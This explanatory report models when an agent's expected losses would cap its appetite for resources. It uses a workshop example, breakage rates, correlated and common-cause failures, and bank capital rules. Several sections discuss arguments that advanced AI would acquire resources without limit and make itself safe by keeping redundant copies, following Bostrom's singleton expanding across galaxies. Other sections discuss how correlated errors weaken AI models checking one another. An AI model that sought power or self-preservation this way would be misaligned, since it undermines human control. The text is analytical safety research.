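# How Expected Loss Grows as an Agent's Holdings Expand, and When a Best Size Exists

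## The question and the terms it needs

An owner of ten identical machines is deciding whether to install an eleventh. This example leaves out the purchase price. Each machine earns 100 a year if it runs, but has a 5 per cent chance of breaking, in which case the owner loses that 100. Ten machines would earn 1,000 if none broke, and the average loss from breakages is 50, so the owner can expect to earn 950. An eleventh machine adds 100 to the earnings before breakages and only 5 to the average loss. The owner should therefore install it, and by the same arithmetic should install a twelfth and a thousandth.

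Now suppose that the eleventh machine would overload the building's wiring, so that a fault in one machine could burn out the others. Average losses go from 50 to 170. The takings still rise by only 100, so the owner clears 930, which is 20 less than with ten machines. In both cases the owner wants to clear as much as possible on average. The faster growth in losses is the only reason the owner now prefers ten machines to eleven instead of always wanting more.

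The same choice arises for a bank with its loans, a state with its territory, or an AI system that can run copies of itself. A few terms make it possible to treat them together. An agent's *holdings*, written n, are the number of units of resource that it controls. Its *expected loss*, L(n), is the probability-weighted average of what it loses when it holds n units: take each possible loss, multiply it by its probability, and add up the results. If one unit is worth v, the net value of holding n units is

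V(n) = vn − L(n).

In the workshop, v is 100, L(10) is 50 and V(10) is 950. Multiplying n by a constant v assumes *linear value*, meaning that the thousandth unit is worth exactly as much as the first. The equation has no separate term for the purchase price, but if every unit costs the same, v can stand for a unit's worth minus its price.

Whether to add a unit depends on the *marginal loss*, L(n + 1) − L(n), which is the extra expected loss that one more unit causes. For the eleventh machine, it is 5 with sound wiring and 120 with overloaded wiring. The average loss per machine is a poor guide. In the overloaded workshop it is about 15, so an owner who compared only that figure with the 100 that a machine earns would wrongly think the eleventh machine worth having. If all eleven machines face the same danger, about 15 of the extra 120 is the new machine's own expected loss, and the other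 105 comes from the added danger to the ten machines the owner already had.

Loss is *proportional* when doubling the holdings doubles it, and *superlinear* when doubling them more than doubles it. Superlinear loss can produce an *interior optimum*, a best size that is neither zero nor as large as possible, if the marginal loss eventually rises above v.

V(n) is an average, so it determines the choice only for a *risk-neutral* agent, one that ranks options by average outcome alone and is indifferent to how widely the outcomes spread. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a choice between a sure $40 and a coin flip for $100. The coin flip is worth $50 on average, so a risk-neutral agent flips. A risk-averse agent may take the $40, though it might well flip if the sure sum were only $5. Risk-averse agents have an obvious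 reason to limit what they put at stake. The harder question is whether a risk-neutral agent would ever prefer to stop expanding.

### Where the question came from

Writers on artificial intelligence asked how much an agent would want before they paid much attention to what it might lose. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", or tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them, including a drive to acquire resources. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a short conference talk, Omohundro (2009) listed these resources as space, time, free energy and matter, and said that systems would seek them because having more helps with almost any goal. His example was a robot built only to win chess games, which would still have a reason to gather computing power for its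 search and money for chess books and tutors.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals because these would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. His list includes resource acquisition, self-preservation and better technology.

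Bostrom also argued that a superintelligence with no rivals to impress would not stop at a modest level of resources, such as enough computing power to run its own mind and perhaps a virtual world. He gave two reasons. With mature technology, an agent can turn matter and energy to almost any purpose, including faster thought, backup systems and stronger defences. Acquiring more would also take much less effort. Once the agent can build a self-reproducing space probe, a single successful launch is enough to acquire a large part of the observable universe, if nobody else lives there, so even slightly useful resources are worth collecting. An agent that cared only about one small region of space would still have reason to harvest the rest, in order to calculate better uses for its region and to defend it. It would keep expanding until the accelerating expansion of the universe carried the remaining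 matter out of reach.

Bostrom limited this strong conclusion to a *singleton*, an agent that faces no significant rivals. Agents that lack the technology to acquire resources easily, or the means to turn raw matter into something useful, may not find it worthwhile to seek more. The same may hold for agents competing with others of similar power, since a latecomer may find that its rivals have already taken everything within reach. For an agent that is unsure whether other superintelligences exist, Bostrom thought the strategic considerations were not yet well understood and might qualify the thesis in important ways.

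Both writers considered loss, but mostly as a reason to own more. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, described systems that harden themselves physically, store their data redundantly, and scatter copies across different places because damage tends to be local. In both accounts, spare resources can be used for backups and walls, so a larger agent is safer. That may well be right for some kinds of holdings, but it doesn't cover the overloaded wiring, where adding a unit endangers the existing ones.

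Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives a more formal version of the claim, which makes the gap easier to locate. Tarsney describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that another does, and more, then its best lottery is at least as good as the other's, whatever the agent's goals are. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose the larger set, and almost certain to do so if that set is wider in every direction. Such an agent will also accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

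Tarsney thinks that more money, energy and computing power may widen the set in this way, but he concedes that this takes "quite a bit of idealization". The idealization fails in the workshop. An owner with eleven machines on bad wiring no longer has access to the prospects of an owner with ten, unless the owner can get rid of the eleventh at no cost (economists call this assumption *free disposal*). For this kind of reason, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, say only that access to more resources could become useful to a system as a means to its goal, depending on the system and its constraints.

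### Useful, but how much?

Knowing that resources are useful to an agent does not tell us how much of them it would pursue. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that writers on the subject often conflate. The weakest is that certain things, such as money or power, would help an agent reach its goals. A stronger claim is that agents are likely to pursue those things. The strongest, which arguments for AI catastrophe need, is that agents are likely to pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad uses himself as an example. Money would help with many of his goals, and he hopes for his monthly pay, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

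The mathematical results on power-seeking do not close this gap. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. It proves that in many environments most reward functions (rules that score each state an agent can be in) favour actions that keep options open. But it only ranks actions by how much power they seek, which doesn't establish whether an agent would ever stop, or at what amount. Thorstad notes that Turner and colleagues also conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but offer little argument for this.

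Thorstad's distinction is sound, though it weakens Bostrom's argument less than it may seem to. Bostrom argued that the amount would be very large because getting more would come to take very little effort. That argument depends on which drawbacks of expansion he includes. He includes the effort of building and launching probes, but not any danger that each addition might pose to what the agent already holds.

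Mark Neyer (2022) made a similar objection in *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"*, posted on the online forum LessWrong. He argued that a well-known model of resource-seeking, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, had simplified away the risk that the agent itself would break down. The replies were sceptical. The AI researcher Richard Ngo thought a capable AI would find a solution to most of the problems Neyer raised. He asked for the strongest case that breakdown risk would remain significant until such systems had invented some particular technology. Another commenter, Donald Hobson, imagined a mature system with redundant parts and good self-repair, and put its chance of breakdown at around 10⁻⁴⁰. Neyer had worked on data-centre reliability at Google, where getting a robot to re-seat optical cables reliably had proved very hard. He granted that many of the problems were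 solvable and asked what the cheapest solution would be.

Most of that exchange concerned how *large* the risk of breakdown is. For a risk-neutral agent its size matters less than its growth. If each machine breaks with a fixed probability of 5 per cent, the owner wants as many machines as possible, and a probability of one in a million changes nothing except the profit. Conversely, a loss that is tiny at first could still set a ceiling if it grew fast enough. So Neyer needed more than the observation that things break, and the sceptics needed more than the observation that a clever agent would make them break less often. (If Hobson's figure were anywhere near right, of course, the ceiling might be too far off for anyone to care about.)

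### Three reasons to stop

An agent might decline to acquire more for at least three different reasons.

An agent may value each additional unit it holds less than the last. Dhoot and colleagues trained language models towards a preference of this sort, in the hope that an AI with bad goals but little use for great wealth would accept a modest payment to cooperate. Their preference gives a wealth of x dollars the utility −e^(−0.01x), where utility is a number measuring how desirable an outcome is. The first $100 raises utility from −1 to about −0.37, a gain of 0.63. The second $100 adds 0.23 and the third 0.09. At $1,000, utility is within 0.00005 of its upper limit of 0, so any further wealth, however large, adds less than 0.00005.

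Yet this agent still prefers more to less. It stops only when some disadvantage of acquiring more outweighs the remaining benefit. Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check that there really are 32, and then to check again. Each check is worth much less than the one before, but if there is no relevant disadvantage and nothing better to do, the agent keeps checking and keeps acquiring resources to do so.

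Acquiring further units may also cost more if the owner has used up the cheap suppliers or rivals hold whatever is left. Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank is another example, since he is put off by the means of getting the money. Bostrom expects this kind of cost to fall with better technology. He also argues that caring less about the distant future would not eventually make an agent stop expanding. Discounting reduces the value of a probe launched in a hundred million years, but it reduces the cost of launching it by the same factor, apart from a constant, so the comparison between them does not change. But a marginal loss that rose with holdings would still grow relative to the value of the new unit, whatever the discount rate.

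Finally, owning more units may bring more loss, as it did in the workshop with bad wiring. Bostrom comes close to this point in a footnote that lists reasons a singleton might choose not to develop some technology. A singleton unsure of staying stable might avoid technologies that threaten it from within, much as a world government might avoid tools that would make rebellion easier. The footnote is about capabilities, and Bostrom does not extend the idea to resources in general.

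We can tell these reasons apart by offering each agent one more machine for free, delivered and installed. The agent with steeply diminishing returns accepts because the machine still adds some value, and the agent that found machines too expensive accepts too. The owner with ten machines and overloaded wiring turns it down, and would pay up to 20 a year to have it taken away. Real agents may have all three reasons at once, but only rising loss can make another unit unwelcome to an agent that values every unit equally and pays nothing to get it. The rest of this report is about that third reason. It assumes that value is linear and the agent is risk-neutral, so any ceiling has to come from L(n).

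Such an agent has unlimited wants if, whatever it holds, there is some larger amount it would rather hold. Its wants can be unlimited even if the amount it can acquire is finite. Bostrom's expanding singleton runs out of reachable galaxies, but its wants are still unlimited because it would take another if one came within range. An agent has a ceiling of its own only if V(n) has a highest point at some finite n, so that no larger holding would suit it better. Where that point falls still matters a great deal. A ceiling at ten machines affects what the owner does this year, but an agent whose ceiling lay beyond the last reachable galaxy would behave exactly as Bostrom described.

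## Independent breakage at a fixed rate

Take the workshop with sound wiring and add a running cost. The owner pays c a year to keep each machine, whether or not it breaks. Each machine breaks during the year with probability p, the *breakage rate*, and earns v if it doesn't. Out of n machines, n(1 − p) survive on average and earn nv(1 − p) between them, while upkeep comes to nc. The net value of holding n machines is therefore

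V(n) = nv(1 − p) − nc = n[v(1 − p) − c].

Expected loss is pvn, so it is proportional to n. The *surviving fraction*, s(n), is the share of holdings the agent can expect to have left after losses. Here it is 1 − p at every size.

The bracket is the average net value of one machine. It does not depend on n, so no breakage rate makes forty machines better than both zero and eighty. If v is 100, p is 2 per cent and c is 5, the bracket is 98 − 5 = 93. Ten machines are then worth 930 a year and a thousand are worth 93,000, so the owner should always take one more. If p is 96 per cent, the bracket is 4 − 5 = −1, every machine loses money on average, and the owner should hold none. At 95 per cent, a machine earns exactly its upkeep on average, and all sizes are equally good.

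Even at a breakage rate of 94 per cent, the bracket is +1, so an owner who expects to lose 94 of every 100 machines each year would still want as many as possible.

Economists have the same result for firms. *Firm and Market Supply*, a chapter of university lecture notes, proves that maximum profit is either zero or infinite for any firm with constant returns to scale, meaning one that can multiply all its inputs and outputs by the same factor. If some plan makes a profit, repeating it n times makes n times the profit, without limit. If no plan makes a profit, the firm can do no better than zero. An economy cannot be in equilibrium while infinite profit is possible, so prices have to move until no plan makes a profit. The obstacle in such a market is worsening prices rather than rising losses.

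### Damage and repairs

A breakdown may cost more than the machine. Suppose that each one also floods a neighbour's premises and the owner has to pay k. The average bill is pkn, and the net value becomes

V(n) = n[v(1 − p) − c − pk].

With p at 2 per cent and k at 1,000, each machine is worth 73 instead of 93. With k at 5,000, it is worth −7. Collateral damage can therefore change the best size from as many machines as possible to none, but it can't produce a best size in between if k is the same for workshops of every size. With the overloaded wiring, k was higher in a fuller workshop because there were more machines to burn.

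Repairs might seem likely to get cheaper with size, since a large team can share out the work. The mathematician William Feller conjectured as much in 1957. Crampes and Renault (2015), in *The Repairman Problem Revisited*, recount that the economists David Levhari and Eytan Sheshinski tested the idea in 1970 and found returns within 1.5 per cent of constant in every case they considered. Crampes and Renault then give a simple proof that returns approach constancy in large fleets. In their model, working machines fail at rate λ and a repairer fixes a broken one at rate μ. If a machine costs c_m and a repairer costs c_r, the cost per working machine is about

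c_m + (λ/μ)(c_r + c_m).

Fleet size does not appear in this formula either. If a machine runs for 100 days between failures and takes four days to repair, λ/μ is 0.04. Keeping 1,000 machines working then takes about 1,040 machines and 40 repairers, and keeping 10,000 working takes ten times as many of both.

### Why a large holding is more predictable

The average loss per machine stays the same as the workshop grows, but the actual loss becomes easier to forecast. If machines break independently, the number that break has an average of pn and a standard deviation (the usual measure of how far results stray from their average) of √(np(1 − p)). Dividing the second by the first gives the relative spread:

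√((1 − p)/(pn)).

The standard deviation of the loss, as a share of the average loss, shrinks as one over the square root of the number of machines. At a breakage rate of 2 per cent, an owner of 100 machines expects to lose 2, with a standard deviation of 1.4, or 70 per cent of the average. An owner of 10,000 expects to lose 200, with a standard deviation of 14, or 7 per cent of the average.

Predictability saves money when running short is expensive. *The Fallacy of Large Numbers*, an online post, describes a fleet of 100 cars, each with a 3 per cent chance of being off the road on a given day. On average 3 are missing, but a firm that wants to break its promises to customers less than once every three years or so must keep 9 spares. By the same standard, a fleet of 10,000 needs about 355 spares, or 3.5 per cent of its cars instead of 9 per cent. One commenter pointed out that the small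 number in the example is the 3 expected failures, not the 100 cars. If 10,000 cars each had a 0.03 per cent chance of failing, the firm would again expect 3 failures, with almost the same uncertainty about the total.

Savings of this kind run out as holdings grow, because random breakdowns give small operations increasing returns that become constant with size (Rothschild and Werden, 1979). Their calculations suggest that most of the benefit of expanding is gone at a fairly small scale. The formula for V(n) is therefore slightly wrong for small holdings. Correcting it would give small owners an extra reason to expand, but wouldn't give large owners a reason to stop.

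Although the relative spread shrinks as n grows, the absolute spread in the workshop rises from 1.4 machines to 14. The economist Paul Samuelson (1963), in *Risk and Uncertainty*, pointed out that an insurer that doubles the number of ships it covers also doubles the range of its possible losses. Samuelson had offered some colleagues a bet on a coin toss in which they would either win $200 or lose $100. One refused a single toss but said he would accept a hundred. Over a hundred tosses the chance of ending up behind is below 1 per cent, though the worst case is a loss of $10,000. Samuelson proved that someone who maximizes expected utility and would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series could lead to must also refuse the series.

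A risk-neutral agent would accept either one toss or a hundred, because it values them at $50 and $5,000. The shrinking spread can reassure an agent that dislikes uncertainty, but it increases V(n) only if surprises are themselves costly, as they were for the car firm.

### Breakage over time

So far the owner has chosen a size for one year. Now suppose that the workshop gains a machines every year and loses a fraction p of those it has. Next year's holdings are n(1 − p) + a. They stop changing when losses equal arrivals, pn = a, which happens at

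n = a/p.

A workshop that adds 10 machines a year and loses 2 per cent of its stock to breakage levels off at 500 machines. If it has 100, it gains 10 and loses 2 in a year, so it grows, while if it has 800, it loses 16 and shrinks. The gap between its holdings and 500 shrinks by 2 per cent a year, so it halves in about 34 years.

The figure a/p is a limit on how much the agent can keep up, and it does not show how much the agent wants. The workshop settles at 500 machines, but a five-hundred-and-first would still bring in 93 a year on average, as each of the others does. Over its whole life it would be worth 4,650 on average, if the owner does not discount the future. The owner would gladly accept a hundred more, even knowing that the stock would drift back towards 500 as machines broke.

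The breakage rate does matter here. Halving p to 1 per cent doubles the level to 1,000, as does doubling the supply of machines. An agent with unlimited wants therefore has good reason to reduce breakage and increase supply.

A real fleet may also stop growing far short of a/p. Backblaze (2026), an online storage company that publishes the failure records of its hard drives, deployed 10,220 drives in the first quarter of 2026. In the same quarter, 1,030 of the drives in its analysis failed, an annual rate of 1.24 per cent. At those rates of deployment and failure, the fleet would eventually level off at about 3.3 million drives, nearly ten times its present size. It will stay smaller than that if the company keeps retiring drives that still work.

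Some resources reproduce, such as animals or programs that copy themselves. If each unit produces g new ones per period on average and breaks with probability p, average holdings change by a factor of 1 + g − p each period, so they compound whenever g is above p. At 3 per cent reproduction and 2 per cent breakage, they double about every 70 periods. *Birth and death processes in phylogenetics and population genetics* (Tavaré, 2025) gives the average size when new units also arrive from outside. If a units arrive each period and g is below p, that average levels off at a/(p − g). With 10 arrivals and 2 per cent breakage, the level is 500 without reproduction, 1,000 with 1 per cent reproduction and 10,000 with 1.9 per cent. If g equals p, average holdings grow by a every period indefinitely.

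A small population can die out even when g exceeds p. If nothing arrives from outside, the chance that a population starting with m units eventually dies out is then (p/g)^m. With g at 3 per cent and p at 2 per cent, that chance is two in three for one unit, 1.7 per cent for ten and around 10⁻¹⁸ for a hundred. This supports Omohundro's case for scattering copies, provided that the copies fail independently.

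The compound growth also depends on g staying constant. In the main model of *Cell Population Growth Kinetics in the Presence of Stochastic Heterogeneity of Cell Phenotype*, the probability that a cell divides falls slowly as the population grows. Holdings that followed a similar rule could level off when g fell to p, but this too would be a limit on supply.

### What the result assumes

The all-or-nothing result rests on four assumptions about the units and their owner.

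| Assumption | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Every unit has the same breakage rate in every period | Ageing, faulty batches, and later units that are riskier than earlier ones |
| Neither the breakage rate nor the damage per breakage depends on n | Overloaded wiring, failures that spread, and attackers drawn to a larger target |
| Value is linear | Units that matter less as holdings grow, and a minimum holding below which the agent cannot carry on |
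| Upkeep per unit is constant | Bulk savings, and supervision or coordination that grows faster than holdings |

The list leaves out independence between failures because average losses would be the same if machines tended to fail together, as long as each machine's breakage rate stayed the same. Independence does matter for the shrinking spread and the extinction formula.

Hard drives do not meet the first assumption exactly. Backblaze's *Are Hard Drives Getting Better?* (2025) found that the failure rate was fairly even for most of a drive's life, starting at about 1.3 per cent a year, and then rose steeply to a peak of 4.25 per cent at ten years and three months. Ageing like this changes the numbers more than the conclusion. An owner can replace p with its average over a machine's life, and a/p with the number of arrivals per year times the average lifespan. Differences between machines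 matter more if the owner acquires the safest first, because each further machine is then riskier than the last. The owner should stop when the next machine would not be worth its upkeep, so there is a best size even though no machine endangers another.

The conclusion depends mostly on the second assumption. A workshop with sound wiring meets it, because the first ten machines keep earning the same amount whatever the owner installs beside them. Outside the workshop, as Sienicki and Sienicki note, acquiring something can change the environment, take up time or provoke a response that reduces its value.

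Backblaze's records allow a rough check of the fixed-rate assumption. In 2018 the company analysed 104,778 drives and found a failure rate of 1.25 per cent, according to StorageNewsletter's *Backblaze HDD Stats for 2018* (2019). Backblaze's *Drive Stats for 2025* covers 344,196 drives, with a rate of 1.36 per cent. If the rate had risen in proportion to the fleet, it would have passed 4 per cent. This is encouraging for the assumption, but it is not a clean test, because the company was also buying different drives and its staff step in when a model starts to fail. In early 2026, for example, they found that switching some drives off and on was contributing to failures, and did it less often. The cost of this staff work belongs in c.

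The same figures suggest that p was not constant from year to year. If every drive had failed independently at a fixed rate of 1.36 per cent, chance would typically have moved the annual rate by about 0.02 percentage points, but the rate fell by 0.19 percentage points between 2024 and 2025. Changes in the age and make of the drives could explain the drop.

Even when value is not linear in holdings, there may be no best size. *Firm and Market Supply* includes a firm whose returns diminish so slowly that, with input and output both priced at 100, its profit from z units of input is 100 − 100/(1 + z). Nine units bring a profit of 90 and ninety-nine bring 99. Profit keeps rising with input but never reaches 100, so the firm has no best size. Value can also be nonlinear when holdings are small. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) models agents that have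 a risk-neutral objective and stop operating if their resources run out. When resources are low, agents with a long future ahead generally act cautiously, while those with a short one take more risks. A unit that keeps the agent operating is worth more than the unit itself earns, which makes a larger reserve more attractive.

The repair model supports constant upkeep only when its assumptions hold. Crampes and Renault assume that repairs are independent over time and that two machines almost never change state at the same moment, but they concede that both assumptions may become harder to justify as the numbers of machines and repairers grow. Their example is a storm that damages every turbine in a wind farm. A repair team sized for separate failures would then face a long queue.

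## Why correlated failures widen the swings but not the average loss

The storm in the wind farm is an extreme case of *correlated failures*, which are failures that tend to happen together. Machines in a workshop may also fail together because they share a power supply, a faulty part or a careless mechanic. If each machine's own chance of breaking stays the same, the owner loses the same number of machines on average whether or not their failures are correlated.

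To prove it, let X_i be 1 if machine i breaks during the year and 0 if it doesn't. The average of X_i is 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p. The number of machines that break is X₁ + X₂ + … + X_n. Writing E for the average,

E[X₁ + … + X_n] = E[X₁] + … + E[X_n] = np.

The first equality is called linearity of expectation, and it holds whether or not the machines fail independently. A table with a row for every way the year could turn out and a column for every machine shows why. Each entry is the row's probability if that machine breaks in that row, and zero otherwise. Adding the entries row by row gives the average number of breakages. Adding them column by column gives p for each machine, or np in total, and the two totals are equal because they add the same entries. If machines tend to break together, the non-zero entries are concentrated in a few rows, but each column still adds up to p, so the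 average is still np.

*Linearity of Expectation*, a textbook chapter by Lehman, Leighton and Meyer, applies the rule to a dinner party where n men get their hats back at random. Each man has a 1/n chance of getting his own hat, so on average one man does, however many there are. The outcomes are not independent, since if all but one of the men have their own hats, the last man must have his too.

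Suppose that damp gets into the workshop one year in ten. Each machine has a 5.5 per cent chance of breaking in a damp year and a 0.5 per cent chance in a dry one, so its overall chance in any year is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1 per cent. An owner of 1,000 machines loses about 55 in a damp year and 5 in a dry one, which averages 10 a year. The average would be the same if the machines broke independently, each with a 1 per cent chance.

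### How much wider the swings become

The pairwise correlation, r, measures how closely two machines' failures go together. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the two machines always break or survive together. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of a single X_i is p(1 − p). To get the variance of the total, add up the n separate variances, then add rp(1 − p) for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of machines. The result is

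np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r].

*Sums of Possibly Associated Bernoulli Variables* (2014) derives the same expression in standardized form. For 1,000 machines with a 1 per cent breakage rate, the average loss is 10 machines whatever r is. The standard deviation is about 3.1 machines if r is 0, 31.6 if r is 0.1 and 99.5 if r is 1. In the damp workshop, r is only about 0.023, but that raises the standard deviation to 15.3.

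A variance cannot be negative, so r cannot fall below −1/(n − 1), which is about −0.001 for 1,000 machines. At that limit, exactly ten machines break every year. In a large holding, then, the correlation between failures can be strongly positive but only slightly negative.

Correlation also removes the reassurance that size gave the owner of independent machines. The standard deviation as a share of the average loss is now

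√((1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]/(pn)),

which for large n settles at √(r(1 − p)/p) instead of shrinking to zero. With p at 1 per cent and r at 0.1, it settles at about 3.1. An owner of a million such machines expects to lose 10,000 a year, with a standard deviation of about 31,500. If the failures were independent, the standard deviation would be about 100. Even a correlation of 0.001, which an owner of ten machines would never notice, leaves the owner of a million with a standard deviation of 31 per cent of the average loss instead of 1 per cent.

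The average can also describe a typical year poorly. If r is 1, the owner loses nothing in 99 years out of 100 and everything in the other, and never loses the average of ten machines. Elmore (2020), in *Modeling Sums of Exchangeable Binary Variables*, discusses a milder version from toxicology, where animals in the same litter tend to share birth defects. The usual model, the beta-binomial, lets the failure probability vary at random between groups. Elmore notes that it can put most of the probability at the extremes, making a result near the average very unlikely. With 1,000 machines, p at 1 per cent and r at 0.1, this model gives a 65 per cent chance that no machine breaks in a given year, against about 1 in 23,000 if failures are independent. An owner who has seen only a few quiet years could easily underestimate p.

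*Exchangeable Bernoulli distributions* (2021) reports that n interchangeable units, each failing with probability p, can produce any distribution of total failures that averages np, depending on how their failures are related.

### Who should mind

A risk-neutral agent would pay nothing to make its machines fail independently. If each machine earns 100 unless it breaks, 1,000 machines earn an average of 99,000 a year before upkeep, at every value of r. V(n) is the same straight line as before, so the agent still wants as many machines as it can get.

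A risk-averse owner would pay to avoid correlated failures. Suppose the owner values money by its square root, so that 40,000 is only twice as good as 10,000. If failures are independent, the workshop is worth nearly as much to this owner as a guaranteed 99,000. If the machines all survive or all break together, it is worth only as much as a guaranteed 98,010, so the owner would pay up to about 990 a year to make the failures independent. Even this owner has no best size, because the workshop that fails all at once is worth 98.01 per machine at any size.

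Samuelson's colleague, who refused one toss of a coin but accepted a hundred, was relying on independence too. If a single toss decided all hundred bets, he would face an even chance of winning $20,000 or losing $10,000. The average gain would still be $5,000. (Someone who keeps staking everything may also be ruined for good, but that is a separate concern about repeated gambles.)

Banking regulation keeps the average and the spread apart. In *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, writes a bank's expected loss as

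EL = PD × EAD × LGD,

where PD is the probability that a borrower defaults, EAD is the amount outstanding at that point and LGD is the share of it that the bank fails to recover. Correlation does not appear. It does appear in the Committee's separate formula for capital, the buffer that keeps a bank solvent when losses exceed their average. The Committee sets this buffer so that losses should exhaust it only about once in a thousand years.

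The two formulas can give very different results for loans with the same default rate. For example, suppose every borrower in a large pool of mortgages and a large pool of revolving consumer credit has a 1 per cent chance of default. The Committee uses a correlation of 0.15 for the mortgages and 0.04 for the consumer credit. (These are correlations between the values of borrowers' assets, so they are not the same as r.) On average, 1 per cent of borrowers default in both pools, but in the once-in-a-thousand-years case the formula implies that about 11 per cent of the mortgages default, compared with 4 per cent of the consumer loans. The mortgage lender needs more capital to cover these losses, because a bank that runs out of capital cannot pay its own debts.

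Correlation between failures does not raise the expected loss if each unit's failure probability, p, stays the same. People often assume it does, perhaps because a year in which everything breaks is easier to picture than the many quiet years that balance it. Another reason is that the same fault often causes both correlation and a larger expected loss. The overloaded wiring in the first example made the machines tend to fail together, but it also raised each machine's chance of burning out from 5 per cent to about 15 per cent, and only that increase raised the owner's average loss. Contagion likewise raises the average loss by raising p.

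### Backups that fail together

The proof counts lost units, so it settles the expected loss only if the harm is in proportion to that count. Backups are the clearest exception. An owner with two copies of a vital file loses little if one copy fails and a great deal if both do. *Model Risk in Credit Risk* (2019) gives the relation that matters here. The probability that two units both fail is

p² + rp(1 − p).

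If an owner keeps two copies of a file and each has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, both fail once in 10,000 years when failures are independent, about once in 920 years when r is 0.1, and once in 100 years when r is 1. The average number of copies lost is 0.02 a year in all three cases. But the file is lost only when both copies fail, so if it is worth 1,000,000, the expected loss is 100 a year with independent copies and 10,000 with fully correlated ones. A risk-neutral owner would pay up to 9,900 a year to replace the correlated copies with independent ones.

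When several units fail at once from a shared cause, reliability engineers call it a *common-cause failure*. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, split the shared cause into a root cause, which makes a unit fail (such as a maintenance error), and a coupling factor, which exposes several units to that root cause (such as the same design, software, staff or location).

The most widely used model of such failures is the *beta-factor model*, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It assumes that a fraction β of each unit's failures come from a shared cause that always disables every unit in the group. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989) splits a unit's total failure probability p into a probability (1 − β)p of failing alone and a probability βp of failing along with all the others.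 These add up to p, so the average number of failures is the same for any β.

Suppose that p is 1 per cent and β is 10 per cent. Each copy of the file then has a 0.9 per cent chance of failing on its own, and there is a 0.1 per cent chance that a shared cause destroys all the copies. The chance of losing two copies is about

0.009² + 0.001 = 0.00108,

or 1 in 925. A third copy would improve independent odds from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. Here it improves them only from 1 in 925 to 1 in 999, and no number of further copies can take them past 1 in 1,000. To do better, the owner has to reduce β by varying the design or the location, or reduce p itself.

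Donald Hobson suggested that a mature AI system with redundant parts might have a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of breaking down. Twenty independent backups that each fail 1 per cent of the time would achieve that. But if β is one in a million, the model puts the chance of losing all twenty at 10⁻⁸. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because real shared causes often spare some of the units. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission found the model reasonably accurate, and only slightly pessimistic, for up to three or four redundant units, but generally too pessimistic for more. Still, justifying a figure like 10⁻⁴⁰ requires an argument about shared causes as well as the number of backups.

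If an agent has ten backups whose failures are correlated, an eleventh is worth almost nothing, so an agent that pays upkeep would stop buying copies sooner. This weakens the argument that a large agent can make itself safe by spending spare resources on backups. But correlation doesn't give the agent a reason to shed any backups, because an extra copy does no harm to the others.

### How large the shared fraction is

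Rausand and Lundteigen report that the checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, gives β values of 0.5 to 5 per cent for the logic units of safety systems and 1 to 10 per cent for sensors and final elements such as valves. They also report complaints that many of the checklist's questions are ambiguous and that its scores look somewhat arbitrary.

Nuclear plants have better records. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes estimates from failures at US plants between 2006 and 2020. When a motor-driven pump in a group of two failed to start, the estimated chance that the event involved both pumps was 1.07 per cent. Since such an event counts as a failure of each pump, this corresponds to a β of about 2 per cent. For failures with environmental causes, such as debris or extreme temperatures, the chance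 was 3.5 per cent. Common-cause events of all kinds fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020, so analysts have less data for their estimates.

AI models that check one another's work look much less independent than the pumps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions that each had three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, against the 33 per cent expected from random choice among the wrong options. Some wrong answers may be more plausible than others, but shared errors make one model a less reliable check on another whatever their cause. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they had different developers and designs. When Kim and colleagues used one model to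 grade others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked the errors it shared with them as correct.

In their hiring simulation, twenty firms consider the same applicants and each interviews a quarter of them. The average applicant therefore gets five interviews however the firms choose, but the share who get none depends on the method. That share is about 0.3 per cent if the firms choose at random, and about 20 per cent if each firm ranks applicants with a language model picked at random from a pool of twenty and interviews the top quarter.

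*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. If the errors average zero and are equally large, the variance formula implies that averaging three forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.78 cuts the typical error by about 8 per cent, compared with 42 per cent if the errors were independent. But these correlations probably exaggerate how far the models share flaws. Two forecasters who both gave every coin toss a 50 per cent chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors, though neither had made a mistake. Even so, as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues, a different supplier or architecture is weak evidence that two models will fail independently, so it is safer to test how the models behave.

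### Thresholds and the cost of replacement

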